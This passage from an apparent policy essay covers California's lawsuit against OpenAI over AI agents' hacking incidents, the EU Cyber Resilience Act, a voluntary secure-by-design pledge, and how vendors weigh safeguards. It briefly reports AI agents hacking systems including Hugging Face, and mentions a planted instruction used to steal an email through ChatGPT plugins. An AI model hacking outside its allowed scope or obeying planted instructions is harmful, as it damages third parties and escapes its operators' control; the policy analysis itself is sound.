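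The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

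The order of events shows that the suit did not cause OpenAI's first changes.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Legal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Disclosed its role and announced strict controls on its research systems | |
| 4 August | | Letter from 15 state attorneys general, telling it to preserve records, made public |
| 18 August | Announced tighter sandboxes and a pause in some training | |
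| 24 August | | Alabama announced a subpoena |
| 26 August | Published its report and new monitoring rules | |
| 30 September | | California served a subpoena |
| 16 November | | California sued |

OpenAI (2026) said in July that the first controls would slow its research. Those controls came before any of the legal steps in the table, so the incident itself best explains them, although OpenAI's lawyers may have expected legal action. The August measures are harder to explain because they followed both the letter from the attorneys general, which MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) summarises, and a month of internal investigation and concern about the next model's abilities.

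The suit could matter more in the future, because California wants a court order that would make OpenAI end the alleged practices and would still bind the company after public attention had faded. The state also asks for any profits from those practices and for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it names. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both entities, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement.

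California argues in its complaint that people who use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments. This is Anderson's point about costs that fall on other people. AI companies will have to expect to bear more of these losses if California wins, but not if it loses or settles for a small amount.

Legal pressure can also work against restrictions. Apple dropped its ban on apps converted from Flash after the European Commission began to investigate, and European competition law may force Apple to give other companies' agents more access to iPhones.

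### The Cyber Resilience Act and the Secure by Design pledge

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, regulates defaults before anything has gone wrong. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must supply these products "with a secure by default configuration" and let users reset them to their original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a tailor-made product. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, they must be on by default, with an easy way to opt out.

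Since 11 September 2026, the law has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Its rules on defaults apply from 11 December 2027, and products already on the market by then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. A company that breaks the main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

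The Act doesn't list features that must be off. Each manufacturer assesses the risks of its own product and applies the requirements on that basis, so a company could argue that a risky feature is safe enough to leave on. The Act also doesn't forbid overrides. A spreadsheet program that blocked macros but offered an "Enable Content" button might comply, even though attackers exploited that weak arrangement for eight years. The Act is likely to cover an AI agent that people install on their computers, but it may not cover a service that people use only through a website.

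In May 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency launched the voluntary Secure by Design pledge with 68 companies, including Microsoft and Google. Each promised to try to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as reducing the use of default passwords and getting more customers to use a second login step. The pledge is not legally binding, and it covers only business software and cloud services. Twelve days after the launch, Microsoft announced Recall, which would be on by default. This did not break the pledge, which excludes consumer products, but it would have been hard to reconcile with a general commitment to secure defaults.

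There is little evidence yet on how well either approach works. The Act's rules on defaults are not yet in force. Companies that signed the pledge have reported improvements, but they chose to sign, and many had probably already planned the same work. The Act has one clear advantage for durability, because a manufacturer that loosens a default after 2027 will have to be able to defend the change to a regulator, whereas a company can abandon the pledge without legal penalty.

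### Measurements and substitutes

Published measurements have helped most when the vendor could fix the problem without removing anything from its product. Google redesigned Chrome's SSL warning after researchers measured how often people ignored it, and far more people obeyed the new one. Some of those researchers also designed the new warning, so the link between the measurement and the redesign is unusually clear. Google lost nothing it was selling, since people could still choose to continue to the site.

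Measurements can also justify removing a safeguard. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers supported its decision to turn off Claude Code's permission prompts by default. Microsoft used data on Vista's prompts when it decided to show fewer of them. In both cases the data gave good reason to think the old prompts worked badly, but the vendor chose what to compare the prompts with.

A restriction is much easier to accept when a substitute keeps the feature's value. Browser makers could drop Flash because HTML5 offered the same video and games, and Microsoft could block macros from strangers because the Mark of the Web let it leave a company's own macros working. But users don't always switch to a substitute on their own. Many Chrome users kept launching Silverlight after Google had listed alternatives, and Google still had to disable it.

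A replacement can also carry the same risk. The GPTs that replaced ChatGPT's plugins still had to read text from strangers and act on people's accounts, the combination that had made it possible to steal an email with a planted instruction.
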